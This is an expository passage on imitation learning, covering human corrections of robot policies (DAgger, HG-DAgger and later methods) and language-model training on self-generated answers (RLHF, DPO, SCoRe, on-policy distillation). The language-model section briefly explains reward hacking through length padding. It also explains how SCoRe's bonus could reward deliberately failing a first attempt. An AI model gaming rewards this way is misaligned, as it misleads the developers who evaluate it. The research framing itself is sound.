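Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, explain why this produces poor labels. People control a machine well when they can see the effects of their actions. With β = 0, none of the expert's actions takes effect, so the expert gets no feedback. With a higher β, only some actions take effect, which feels like a lag in the controls. People adapt to lag, so their labels drift from how they would normally drive. Pilots who know that an automatic system is limiting their control tend to overcorrect, and repeated overcorrection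 can make an aircraft oscillate.

### Taking over and handing back

The alternative that Kelly and colleagues propose, human-gated DAgger or HG-DAgger, lets the person decide who is in control at any moment.

1. Developers train a first policy by behaviour cloning on ordinary expert recordings.
2. The policy runs while a person watches.
3. If the person judges that the policy has entered an unsafe situation, they take control.
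4. The person steers back to safety without interference, and the software records each observation together with the person's action.
5. The person hands control back, and the policy continues.
6. After a batch of runs, developers add the new recordings to all the earlier data, train the next policy on the whole dataset and return to step 2.

Only the frames from step 4 become training targets. If a person takes over for four seconds of a one-minute run recorded at ten frames a second, the dataset gains 40 examples and the other 560 frames go unused.

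The person's labels should be better in HG-DAgger than in DAgger, because the person is driving while giving them. But HG-DAgger records no labels until the person notices a problem, so it misses the moment when the error began, which DAgger's expert also labels. Its data show how to recover from an error more than how to avoid it. The DAgger bounds assume labels along the learner's whole path, so they don't apply directly.

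Kelly and colleagues compared the methods on a driving task in which a car weaves between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Each method started with 10,000 expert examples and added up to 2,000 in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster than DAgger, which became unstable in the later rounds as the human's actions took effect less often. The team then used a real car with simulated obstacles. A safety driver monitored the car while a second person supplied the corrections through a separate steering wheel and pedals. Although the obstacles were simulated, the team had to halt some drives when real pedestrians or other vehicles entered the area. In the test drives, the cloned policy left the road six times and hit one simulated car. DAgger's policy left the road once and hit one simulated car, and HG-DAgger's did neither. The tests used only five obstacle layouts and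 produced few such events, so Kelly and colleagues treat the results only as a reason for further testing.

The method also needs a person who can recognise danger quickly and react in time, and Kelly and colleagues say it is unsuitable where nobody can do this. Staying alert gets harder as the policy improves and takeovers become rare, which is a serious problem for the supervisors of self-driving cars.

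### Robots that call for help

In *robot-gated* methods, software decides when a person takes over. EnsembleDAgger, which Kelly and colleagues build on, trains several networks and lets the policy act only while the difference between their proposed actions, called *doubt*, stays below a threshold. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) bases the decision on novelty and risk, and limits the amount of human help. If such signals were reliable, nobody would have to watch every robot all the time.

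Setting the threshold is difficult. Kelly and colleagues set it by recording the doubt at each human takeover and averaging the last quarter of those values, which came from the best-trained policies. In simulation, their finished policy crashed about once every 1,650 metres when it started in situations below the threshold, and about once every 130 metres when it started above it. They used the threshold to assess the policy and left automatic switching to later work.

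However, disagreement measures how unfamiliar a situation is, not whether the policy is wrong. Networks trained on the same data can share a mistake, such as the stop-sign error that Waymo's researchers warned about, and their outputs would then agree.

### Are corrections better than more demonstrations?

By 2026 many robotics teams were using human-gated corrections to improve policies first trained on demonstrations. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, tested whether corrections improved a policy more than extra demonstrations did. Their robot had two hands with 20 joints each and performed tasks with a marker pen. They started with 200 demonstrations per task, then added either corrections or an equal number of extra demonstrations. Corrections gave higher success rates on all four tasks where operators could use them,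 with 20 trials per policy. For passing the marker from one hand to the other, success rose from 10 per cent to 65 per cent after 50 corrections and 70 per cent after 100.

That comparison is per episode, but corrected episodes take longer. Zhu and colleagues estimate that 100 corrected episodes take 3.9 hours of work, including time spent watching and resetting, while 100 demonstrations take 2.0 hours. An operator could therefore record about 195 demonstrations in the time 100 corrected episodes take, so the advantage of corrections is probably smaller per hour than per episode.

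The training method matters as well. *FlowDAgger* (Murray, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave several methods 50 additional runs on each of twelve simulated tasks. The original policy succeeded 53 per cent of the time. Ordinary demonstrations raised this to 71 per cent, while two common ways of learning from corrections raised it to only 68 and 64 per cent.

The paper's own method reached 78 per cent. It relies on a feature of many robot policies, which produce an action by transforming random noise. The software works backwards from a human correction to the noise that would have produced it, then trains a small network to choose suitable noise in similar situations. The original policy stays unchanged, which helps the robot keep its other skills. After adapting to a hammering task, the robot still succeeded 88 per cent of the time on five unrelated tasks, down from 96 per cent. Retraining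 the whole policy on hammering demonstrations cut that figure to 2 per cent.

Murray and colleagues trained real robots on 5 to 20 episodes in which a person intervened, then ran 30 trials on each of eight tasks. The success rate rose most for packing a toolbox, from 13 to 80 per cent, compared with 63 per cent after training on demonstrations. Their method beat demonstrations on six tasks, tied on pushing a button and did slightly worse at stacking Jenga blocks.

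Other results are harder to attribute to the corrections. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DeMaVLA*, trained one policy to take shirts, skirts, trousers and towels from a basket and fold them. Over 20 trials per type of item, it succeeded 92.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with 76.3 per cent for an existing model that they fine-tuned for the same tasks. The two models also differed in design and earlier training. Su and colleagues suggest tracking the rate of takeovers to judge whether more corrections are needed. That rate would also fall if the operator became less attentive or more tolerant, so developers would still need trials in which the robot works alone.

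### Whole runs or only the interventions

*Pixel-UMI* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) directly tests HG-DAgger's rule that only the person's actions should become training targets. The first policy learned from recordings of people doing tasks with hand-held copies of the robot's grippers. These demonstrations are easy to gather because they don't require a robot. But the recordings capture movement without force, so they don't show how hard to press a cardboard tab into its slot.

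The researchers measured progress on two tasks, folding a box and hanging up a jacket. They ran 20 trials per condition and gave harder stages more weight in the score. The first policy averaged 6.82 per cent. An operator then corrected the robot until there were 60 successful runs per task, and the team retrained the policy from scratch. Average progress rose to 50.68 per cent, and to 79.77 per cent after a second round.

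The second round helped because the robot now got far enough into the task to make new mistakes. An operator can't correct how a robot crimps the edges of a box if the robot never completes the first fold.

Those scores come from training on whole corrected runs, including the policy's own actions. Training on the interventions alone gave 47.27 per cent progress after one round and 69.77 per cent after two, which is about three and ten points lower. The advantage of whole runs is a little surprising, since they include the actions that made the operator step in. But every run in the dataset ended in success, so most of the policy's actions were probably good enough to copy.

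Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, found the opposite with a real robot arm. Their policies got worse when the training data included stretches in which nobody intervened, probably because the robot's own actions were poor. Murray and colleagues draw half of each training batch from corrections and half from runs the policy completed successfully. Selecting successful runs may explain why the policy's own actions helped in one study and hurt in another, but neither Liu's team nor Smith's tested this.

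Liu and colleagues also trained a policy on the corrected robot runs without the original human demonstrations, and it reached 73.41 per cent. The demonstrations added little to the final training set. They mainly served to produce a policy good enough to correct, because operators often struggled to complete these tasks by remote control alone.

### The moment of takeover

People take over when they notice a problem, which may be well after it began. In *When, Where, and What to Correct*, Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026) examined what a robot can learn from these moments. Their humanoid robot stacked trays, put a marker into a narrow groove and stacked cups. In about eight to ten runs per task, a person nudged the arm with a hand-held controller when necessary, and the software added each nudge to the robot's action.

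The researchers wanted a detector that would recognise when the robot needed correcting. The first one, trained on the moments when a person was making a correction, fired in none of ten later runs in which the robot worked alone. They then trained another on the five steps before each correction, leaving out the correction itself, and it fired in all ten.

The first detector failed because, during a correction, the person had already moved the arm somewhere the robot wouldn't have taken it alone. A detector can therefore learn to recognise signs of human help that never appear when the robot is unsupervised. The detector suffers from distribution shift, as the policy did.

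A detector can fire in every run but at the wrong times. On marker recordings that Singh and colleagues kept out of training, the better detector found only 17 of the 36 points at which a person began a correction. A robot relying on it to call for help would have missed more than half the times a person thought help was needed. The researchers used it for the less critical job of deciding when a small learned adjustment should be active. They also warn that people differ in when they step in, so a detector based on one operator may not suit another.

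Copying the human corrections didn't help. In 36 trials, 12 on each of the three tasks, the unmodified policy succeeded 12 times and a version that copied the nudges succeeded 11 times. Singh and colleagues did better by using the nudges only to decide when the robot should adjust its movements and in which directions. The robot then learned the adjustments by trial and error, with a reward for completing the task, and succeeded 27 times. Singh and colleagues argue that a nudge can be sensible at the time and still lead to failure, for instance by moving a cup so that it later knocks over another. A policy that copies nudges can't learn this. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the copying version could adjust the arm in more directions.

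Zhu and colleagues deal with late takeovers by rewinding the robot. Their software stores the robot's positions from the last five seconds. When the operator sees a failure coming, they choose one of these positions, and the robot moves back to it before the correction begins. The data can then include the right action at about the point where the error started, which ordinary HG-DAgger would miss.

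The operator's hand may be in a different pose from the robot's, and an immediate switch would make the robot's fingers jump. The software therefore shows both poses so the operator can match them, and it switches control gradually over two seconds. Otherwise, the first frames of a correction might mostly show the robot's hand moving to match the operator's.

Rewinding the robot's movements doesn't undo their effects on other objects. In one of the five tasks, the robot turns a marker within its hand. The software can return the fingers to an earlier position but not the marker, so the researchers couldn't use corrections for that task. Rewinding also wouldn't undo a spill or repair a torn box.

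### Correcting a plan before the robot carries it out

*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents PHIL, a system that lets a person step in before a robot makes a mistake. The operator wears a headset that draws the robot's planned movement in the room as coloured lines, and takes over if the plan looks wrong. Each plan covers the next 1.5 seconds, and the software updates it every half second.

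While the person is in control, the policy keeps planning in shadow mode. The software pairs each plan the operator rejected with the movement the robot actually made over the same 1.5 seconds. Training then teaches the policy to prefer the actual movement to the rejected plan, while it continues to imitate the original demonstrations. HG-DAgger records only what the person did, so it has no equivalent of the rejected plan.

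Jiang and colleagues tested four tasks: picking up a banana, folding a towel, completing a toy cooking sequence with a pot and carrot, and putting a lemon in a drawer. With one type of policy, PHIL averaged 70.3 per cent success across different numbers of demonstrations, against 44.0 per cent for HG-DAgger. Each method used five correction episodes per condition.

That comparison changed both the preview and the training method. The researchers also tested them separately, using the fewest demonstrations for each task. The table gives the average success rate over the four tasks, with 25 trials per task.

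| When the operator corrected | Training by imitation | Training on preferences |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the robot's movement | 37% | 31% |
| After seeing the planned movement | 40% | 54% |
| A mixture of both | 52% | 12% |

With plain imitation, the preview made little difference on average and made towel folding slightly worse. The gain came from combining the preview with preference training. But plain imitation on mixed data did almost as well as the full PHIL method, without needing the rejected plans. The exact ranking may not hold elsewhere, because each condition had only five episodes and nobody would have predicted the drop to 12 per cent from the other results.

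The preview had a clearer effect on unnecessary recovery movements. Operators who correct errors after they happen record many recoveries, and the policy can learn to make recovery movements when nothing is wrong. In 120 successful runs, policies trained by HG-DAgger on ordinary corrections made 214 unnecessary recovery movements, compared with 21 for those trained on previewed corrections.

Previewing therefore reduces the number of imperfect actions a robot takes, but it also yields fewer examples of real recoveries, which may be why the mixture worked best for imitation. A preview also shows only the robot's intended movement, so the operator can't tell from it that a towel is about to slip. Jiang and colleagues don't report whether the headset saved operator time.

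### Sharing control during a correction

In the method of Smith and colleagues, the policy keeps some control even after the person steps in. The robot carries out a weighted average of the two actions,

action = (1 − α) × human action + α × policy action,

where α is between 0 and 1. The policy gets more weight when its action points in the same direction as the person's and when the situation resembles its training data. The person gets more weight by pushing harder on the controller. During corrections by experienced operators, α averaged 0.5, so control was about evenly split.

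Smith and colleagues trained policies to put a can in a cupboard and to scoop almonds into a bag. After five rounds of 15 episodes, the policy trained on blended corrections succeeded in 70 per cent of 20 cupboard trials, compared with 40 per cent for HG-DAgger. On the almond task, the success rates were 50 and 15 per cent. The advantage was smaller on two simulated tasks, and on a third both methods levelled off at about 90 per cent. Blending made the changes of control smoother and kept the corrections closer to the policy's existing movements, which may have made them easier to learn.

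The saving in operator time was small, at 5.9 per cent. The two operators in the main experiments co-wrote the paper, so they knew which method they were using. A study with 14 novices also found that blending made data collection faster, although the participants didn't report a clear difference in workload. The novices' corrections produced weaker policies than the experts' did. When novices used HG-DAgger for the almond task, the resulting policies never completed it.

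Blending somewhat reduces the operator's authority. In a simulated coffee-making task, the robot took 0.20 seconds to follow the person's command closely, compared with 0.15 seconds with HG-DAgger. With α fixed at 0.5, it took 1.15 seconds. A delay of that length hardly matters when a robot is working over a bowl of almonds, but it could matter a great deal in a moving car. The policy also has the most influence when it is confident, so a confident mistake is harder to correct unless the person pushes hard.

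### What changes with 96 robots

Previews and blending both require an operator to watch one robot at a time. Letting the robot finish and labelling the run a success or failure takes less work. Zhu and colleagues estimate that 100 such runs take 1.2 hours of work, less than a third of the time needed for corrections. They used the labels as rewards for reinforcement learning, which raised success at passing the marker from 70 to 100 per cent in 150 runs. Success at turning the marker in the hand, where corrections were impossible, rose from 50 to 100 per cent in 100 runs. However, the method helped little if the starting policy succeeded less than about 20 per cent of the time, so corrections may still be needed to reach that rate.

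*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) applies a similar division of labour to up to 96 robots. Developers first trained a shared policy on demonstrations and HG-DAgger corrections from several robots. They then stopped collecting corrections and let the robots work alone, while operators marked the outcome of each run and reset the scene.

When a run failed, the software took up to three seconds of observations from just before the end. It searched successful runs from the whole fleet for the stretches that looked most similar, and the policy trained on those stretches more often. The policy never copied actions from the failed run. One robot's failure could therefore give the shared policy more training on a movement that another robot had done correctly.

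The developers tested each task 120 times, on two robots that had supplied no training data. In a phone-packaging task, learning with 96 robots cut failures from 25 to 2, raising the success rate from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent. Across all five tasks, the final policies succeeded between 93.3 and 99.2 per cent of the time. During the 96-robot run, one of the robots or its software developed a fault every 22 minutes on average, but the others kept working, and faults took up only 1.3 per cent of total robot time.

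Larger fleets generally produced better policies, but every robot ran for the same length of time, so larger fleets also supplied more data. The result doesn't show that 96 robots working for an hour would teach a policy more than one robot working for 96 hours. The developers also dropped human takeovers to avoid needing more operators as the fleet grew, so the result doesn't show that takeovers work at this scale. People still had to reset the scene after each run.

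The fleet can also learn only from successes that at least one robot has achieved. If every robot drops the phone in the same way, the search will still return the most similar successful stretches, but none of them will show how to recover. A person would have to take over and demonstrate the recovery.

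## Language models trained on their own answers

When a language model writes a bad practice answer, the training software can discard it and ask for another, whereas somebody has to pick up the phone a robot has dropped before the next attempt. Developers therefore let language models make mistakes on a scale that would be impractical for any robotics team, and researchers argue mainly about whether learning from those mistakes is worth the computing time.

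A language model is a policy whose actions are *tokens*, the words or word fragments it writes one at a time. Its situation is the user's request plus everything it has written so far, and its horizon T is the length of the answer in tokens. A wrong sign early in a calculation becomes part of the situation for every later token.

### The RLHF loop

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a model writes answers, and people, or a network that imitates them, judge those answers. Training then makes the better answers more likely. Training usually starts from a *reference model*, which has already learned to copy good answers.

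1. The reference model writes two answers to each of many requests.
2. People choose the better answer in each pair.
3. Developers train a *reward model* to predict these choices by giving each answer a score.
4. The model in training, which begins as a copy of the reference model, writes new answers.
5. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) makes high-scoring answers more likely.
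6. The updated model writes more answers, and steps 4 and 5 repeat.

The scores have a definite meaning. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the reward model's estimate of the chance that a person prefers the first is

e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)).

A lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of three points means 95 per cent.

The answers in step 4 are on-policy, but people compared only answers from the reference model. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) therefore class the basic procedure as a form of offline learning, even though the model writes new text throughout.

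### Why the reward model goes out of date

Suppose people compared answers of 50 to 200 words and usually preferred the longer one because it covered more. A reward model trained on these comparisons may then score answers higher just for being longer, which does little harm while answers stay in that range. But after many updates, the language model may write 1,000 words of padding and get its highest score yet. This is *reward hacking*, earning a high training score in a way the designers did not intend. Tajwar and colleagues note that real human preference data do tend to favour much longer answers.

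The reward model is subject to distribution shift, just as a cloned policy is, because each update to the language model can move its answers further from the ones people compared.

Developers usually slow this down by charging the model for moving away from the reference model. The training goal becomes the average score minus β times the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. To compute it, the software takes answers the current model has written and averages the logarithm of how much more likely they are under the current model than under the reference model. An answer that has become 100 times more likely contributes 4.6, so with β = 0.1 it costs 0.46 points of score. (This β is unrelated to DAgger's.)

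The penalty limits the damage from an outdated reward model but doesn't update it. To update it, developers can sample answers from the current model, ask people to compare them, and retrain the reward model on both the old and new comparisons. In the padding example, a few comparisons between a padded answer and a concise one would expose the error, whereas thousands more comparisons between answers of 50 to 200 words might not. As in DAgger, people label situations that the learner has reached, but here the labels train the reward model directly and the policy only indirectly.

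### Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) removes both the reward model and the sampling. It trains the policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)] ),

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). With β = 0.1, the loss starts at 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, it falls to 0.63.

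One advantage of this design, according to *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), is that the answers can come from any model, so developers can reuse old datasets or another company's outputs. The paper lists as a weakness that there is no theorem for how much a lower loss improves the expected reward.

One possible reason is that the loss depends only on how much the preferred answer's probability changes relative to the rejected answer's. If the preferred answer becomes half as likely and the rejected answer an eighth as likely, the loss is again 0.63, but the probability that both answers lost must have gone to answers outside the dataset. Tajwar and colleagues found that DPO made both answers less likely in a model with 1.4 billion parameters. In a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on pairs that differed more in quality, the preferred answers became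 more likely. They conclude that the freed probability can go to good answers or bad ones.

### Which answers the data must cover

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) explains the difference between RLHF and DPO in terms of *coverage*, meaning how well the answers in the data represent those a policy might write. *Global coverage* requires the reference model to give a reasonable probability to every possible answer. *Partial coverage* requires this only for answers favoured by policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference model.

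Imagine a request with three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model writes A and B equally often and C once in a thousand attempts, so the dataset compares only A with B. Suppose the comparisons imply that A should be 1.5 times as likely as B. Both of these policies satisfy them perfectly:

| Policy | A | B | C | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.02 |
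| Strayed | 6% | 4% | 90% | 5.9 |

The DPO loss is identical for the two policies, even if C is nonsense. Under RLHF, the strayed policy would write C nine times out of ten during training. Each time, the KL penalty would be high because the reference model almost never gives that answer, so the software can detect the problem without anyone judging C.

This simplifies Song and colleagues' construction. They prove that DPO can fail this way even when the scores implied by its policy are almost exactly right, on average, for answers the reference model writes. If those scores have an average squared error of ε, DPO's shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to C_global √ε. For RLHF with an equally accurate reward model, the shortfall is at most proportional to C_partial √ε. C_global measures how much more likely any policy can make an answer than the reference model does, and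 C_partial measures the same thing for only the policies close to the reference model. If the constants are 1,000 and 10, RLHF's guarantee is a hundred times tighter.

The RLHF guarantee assumes that the reward model's scores have a limit, since a large enough score for C would outweigh any penalty. Developers can impose this limit by clipping the scores. The theorem describes a possible failure of DPO rather than a typical one. Networks tend to treat similar answers alike, and Song and colleagues give an example in which this lets DPO raise the probability of a good answer that is missing from the dataset.

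They also tested a hybrid method, HyPO, which keeps DPO's fixed comparisons but samples unlabelled answers from the current model to compute the KL penalty. On a summarisation task, a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, was 44.4 per cent with DPO and 50.5 per cent with HyPO, and its KL divergence was 69 with DPO and 49 with HyPO. With a larger chat model, DPO reduced the score on a conversation benchmark from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. PPO still had a higher win rate than HyPO on summarisation, but some of the benefit of on-policy data seems to come simply from measuring how far the policy has moved from the reference model.

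### When fresh answers help

Tajwar and colleagues asked when sampling from the current model improves results. They kept each update at 64 answers and varied how stale the answers were. If the software collects 64 answers at a time, every update uses answers from the current model. If it collects 256, it makes four updates before sampling again, and the last uses answers from a model three updates old.

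They began with artificial tasks in which the reward depended only on length, so they could check the true reward as well as the reward model's estimate. Fresher samples gave faster learning and better results when the goal was the shortest possible answer, which the starting model rarely wrote. Freshness made little difference when the goal was an answer close to the average length of 203, which the starting model already wrote often. It mattered most when the goal was again a short answer but the comparisons came mainly from artificially shortened text, which was unlike the starting model's own.

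Fresh samples also helped on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions, where another reward model stood in for human judges. This is a little surprising, because the fresh samples added no new human judgements. The reward model had learned from the same comparisons the offline methods could use. Sampling presumably helps by applying those judgements to answers the dataset lacks, which works only as long as the reward model is accurate on those answers.

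Somewhat stale answers did not hurt PPO, which did about as well with eight updates on each batch of answers as with one, because it excludes answers whose probability has changed too much since the model wrote them. DPO can also be trained online. When Tajwar and colleagues sampled several answers from the current model, ranked them with the reward model and applied the DPO loss to the resulting pairs, the method beat both ordinary DPO and PPO on the short-answer tasks.

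Later work has mostly confirmed these findings and made them more precise. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that coverage, which earlier theory treated as fixed, improves during on-policy training if each batch is large enough. Each update moves the policy closer to the target, so its next answers are more informative about the target. A learner that samples only from the starting model doesn't get this improvement, and in the worst case it needs four times as many comparisons to halve its error.

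*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) restates the coverage result and describes iterative DPO, which alternates between collecting comparisons of the current model's answers and training on them. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) also states that online methods improve coverage, but gives equal weight to the computation needed to collect the data.

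That cost is high for a research agent, which may search and read many documents before it answers. *OffSeeker* (2026) had such an agent attempt each task several times, then paired each of its two best attempts with each of its two worst. This gave about 21,000 pairs for DPO, which implies roughly 5,000 tasks. The data were on-policy when the agent produced them and became less so with every update. Many developers now have to decide how often to refresh the data.

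### Learning to correct its own mistakes

Stale data are especially harmful when a model is learning to correct its mistakes, because those mistakes change as it learns. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). A model attempted a problem, received a prompt warning that there might be an error, and tried again. The prompt didn't reveal whether the first attempt was right.

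Without special training, language models often did worse on their second attempt. On 500 competition mathematics problems, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 52.6 per cent on the first attempt and 41.4 per cent on the second. It corrected wrong answers on 4.6 per cent of the problems and replaced right answers with wrong ones on 15.8 per cent.

An obvious remedy is to collect wrong answers, pair each with a right one and train the model to turn the wrong answer into the right one. Kumar and colleagues tried this with answers from the original model. They also developed an on-policy method called SCoRe. For coding, they trained Gemini 1.0 Pro and tested it on both its own programs and programs that another model had written.

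| Training | Repairs another model's programs | Own first attempt | Own second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | 53.7% | 56.7% | +3.0 |
| Fixed corrections | 59.8% | 56.1% | 54.3% | −1.8 |
| SCoRe | 60.6% | 52.4% | 64.6% | +12.2 |

Training on a fixed set of corrections made the model almost as good as SCoRe at repairing someone else's programs, but its attempts to correct its own programs now did more harm than good.

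The two coding tests use different problems, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the first attempt. A mathematics test does isolate it, because it uses the same problems for both sources of first attempts. Training on fixed corrections made the model slightly better at correcting the original model's first attempts and worse at correcting its own. Its overall result still improved, from a loss of 11.2 points between attempts to a gain of 1.8, mainly because it changed fewer right answers to wrong ones.

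Training a model on its own corrections doesn't solve the whole problem. Kumar and colleagues also kept only the runs in which the model had turned a wrong answer into a right one, trained it on those, and repeated the process three times. Its second attempts were still 14.2 points less accurate than its first. Adding examples in which a right answer stayed right prevented most changes from right to wrong, but second attempts were then only 0.4 points more accurate than first attempts. When they added such examples to the fixed set of corrections, accuracy was the same on both attempts, and the model neither corrected nor spoiled any answers.

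They call this *behaviour collapse*. Ordinary reinforcement learning on fresh answers also produced it, because a model can earn full reward by getting the first attempt right and then repeating it. On the training problems, this strategy works as well as learning to correct errors, but it doesn't help when the first attempt at a new problem is wrong.

SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. In the first, only the second attempt earns a reward, and a KL penalty holds the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. The model can't raise its reward much by improving the first attempt, so it has to learn to improve on it. In the second stage both attempts earn a reward, and the second also earns a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁), where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With α = 2, the totals are

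- 3 for wrong, then right;
- 2 for right both times;
- 0 for wrong both times; and
- −1 for right, then wrong.

These totals make reward hacking possible. With any α above 1, a model that could control its errors would get more reward by deliberately getting the first attempt wrong and then correcting it. The mathematics results show no sign of this, since first-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6 to 60.0 per cent. On coding it fell slightly, by only about two problems.

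SCoRe's second attempts on mathematics reached 64.4 per cent accuracy, 4.4 points higher than its first attempts. The gain was 2.2 points without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus. Each of these drops amounts to about ten problems out of 500, so the contribution of each part is less certain than the overall improvement. Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of correction and don't know whether further rounds would help as much.

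### A teacher that marks every token

SCoRe's reward shows only whether a whole answer was right. *On-policy distillation* provides feedback on every token. A student model writes an answer, and a teacher model, usually a stronger one, computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point in the student's text. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRD*, give the standard loss as

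L = E[ Σ_t KL(p_t ‖ q_t) ], with KL(p_t ‖ q_t) = Σ_v p_t(v) log( p_t(v) / q_t(v) ).

p_t(v) is the student's probability of writing token v at position t, q_t(v) is the teacher's, and both depend on what the student has written so far. E is the average over requests and the student's answers. This is called the *reverse* KL divergence because the student's probabilities weight the sum, so the largest penalties fall on tokens that are likely under the student but unlikely under the teacher.

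Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, "plus" and "minus". Halfway through a calculation, the student gives "plus" a probability of 0.9 and the teacher gives it 0.2. The loss at this position is

0.9 log(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.8) = 1.35 − 0.21 = 1.15, after rounding.

If training moves the student to 0.5 for each token, the loss falls to 0.22, and it reaches zero when the two models agree.

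Real vocabularies can have about 150,000 tokens, so computing the full sum takes a lot of memory. Many developers therefore use only the token that the student wrote. In the example, "plus" then gives a penalty of log(0.9/0.2) = 1.50 and "minus" gives −2.08. The average over many samples is still 1.15, but any single value can be far from that average. Yang and colleagues show that this noise dominates the signal late in training, when student and teacher almost agree.

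The arrangement closely resembles DAgger, with the teacher as the expert. DAgger's human expert names one action in each situation, while the teacher gives a probability for every token and needs only computing time. Most versions also discard old answers instead of adding them to a growing dataset.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, show a case where the student badly needs this help. They compressed models by storing most of their numbers in fewer than three bits each on average, then retrained them to match the uncompressed originals on fixed text. The retrained models kept 82 per cent of the originals' performance on short questions but only 35 per cent on a set of mathematics problems.

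Compounding error appears to explain much of the gap, because each of a compressed model's predictions is slightly off and the mathematics answers are long. One small model repeated itself at the end of 70 per cent of its mathematics answers, compared with 12 per cent for the original, and 95 per cent of its answers reached the length limit. After on-policy distillation, the repetition rate fell to 17 per cent and accuracy rose from 10.4 to 24.2 per cent, close to the original's 27.2. Across four models, average retention on the mathematics problems doubled to 70 per cent. But the training also rewarded correct final answers, so these gains can't be attributed entirely to the teacher's marks on the student's text.

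### Well-tuned recordings can do as well

By 2026 several leading developers were using on-policy distillation to combine specialist models into one. In October 2026, Xie, Friedman and colleagues at Apple and Duke University published *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, which questioned whether the method deserved its reputation. They trained specialist teachers from a shared starting model, then trained that same starting model to combine the teachers' skills. They compared on-policy distillation with plain imitation of recorded teacher answers and with two intermediate methods.

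They tuned each method separately on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. On the largest model, all four methods recovered between 96.9 and 99.3 per cent of the teachers' gains on the tasks the teachers had trained for. No method had a consistent advantage across the other models. On-policy distillation took 383 hours of processor time on one mix of tasks and 416 on another, compared with 26 and 18 for imitation. Generating the student's answers took up most of the time for on-policy distillation. These figures exclude the one-off processor time for generating the teachers' recordings, which developers can reuse.

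Xie and colleagues argue that earlier studies compared on-policy distillation with poorly tuned imitation. In their experiments, changing the *learning rate*, which sets the size of each update, shifted imitation's validation score by up to 11.3 points. Keeping only successful teacher answers added 6.5 to 7 points to imitation's recovery but at most 1.6 to on-policy distillation's. They then reran four published comparisons, for the methods Open-MOPD, SKD, TCOD and ReOPD, with better-tuned training and only successful teacher answers.

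| Method in the original study | Published on-policy lead | Lead after the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Open-MOPD | 5.5 points | 0.5 points |
| SKD | 6.6 points | 2.8 points |
| TCOD | 34.3 points | 2.8 points |
| ReOPD | 6.0 points | 0.1 points |

In three of the reruns, the researchers tuned the settings on the same benchmarks they reported, but the pattern is still hard to dismiss.

It also fits the theory of Foster and colleagues, who showed that expert recordings can be enough when the learner can represent the expert's policy. A student and teachers that share a design and a starting point come close to meeting that condition. Xie and colleagues found a trade-off with 8-billion-parameter teachers and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, a difference in size that might be expected to favour on-policy distillation. On a set of agent tasks, imitation recovered 99.3 per cent of the teachers' gains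 and on-policy distillation only 73.3 per cent. But imitation also reduced the student's scores on other tasks by 14.8 points, compared with 3.3 for on-policy distillation.

Better use of the teacher's text can also reduce compounding error. In *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026) distinguish points where the next token must be exact, such as a plus sign in a proof, from points where several words would do. They trained students on a mixture of the token the teacher chose, which suits the exact points, and the teacher's full set of probabilities, which suits the flexible ones. The mixture made students match the teacher less closely on the teacher's text but more closely on text the students wrote themselves. It beat their on-policy baselines and reduced the resources needed for training by a factor of 9.7.

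### When the teacher is lost as well

DAgger assumes that the expert knows what to do wherever the learner ends up. In November, *Meet Students Where They Are* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption for language models by having a teacher model finish solutions that a student model had started. The teacher solved 61.0 per cent of competition mathematics problems when working alone, but only 28.9 per cent when continuing from half of the student's solution and 22.4 per cent when continuing from nine-tenths. A second teacher's success rate fell less, from 46.6 per cent alone to 37.1 per cent at the halfway point.

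This comes close to directly measuring whether mistakes are recoverable, because a competent teacher takes over partway through a solution and often fails. But some of the half-finished solutions contained no error, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test how well the teacher continues from half of its own solution, so length may account for part of the drop.

Their remedy is to train the teacher before the student. They cut student solutions at random points and rewarded the teacher for reaching the right answer from there. After this, the first teacher's success rate from the halfway point rose to 49.9 per cent, although its success rate when working alone fell by 6.6 points. Students of the adapted teachers scored 3.8, 3.0 and 0.8 points higher in three pairings. In the two pairings where they tried it, giving the teacher the same amount of extra training on complete problems helped students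 less. A teacher's own test scores are therefore a poor guide to how well it can correct a student.

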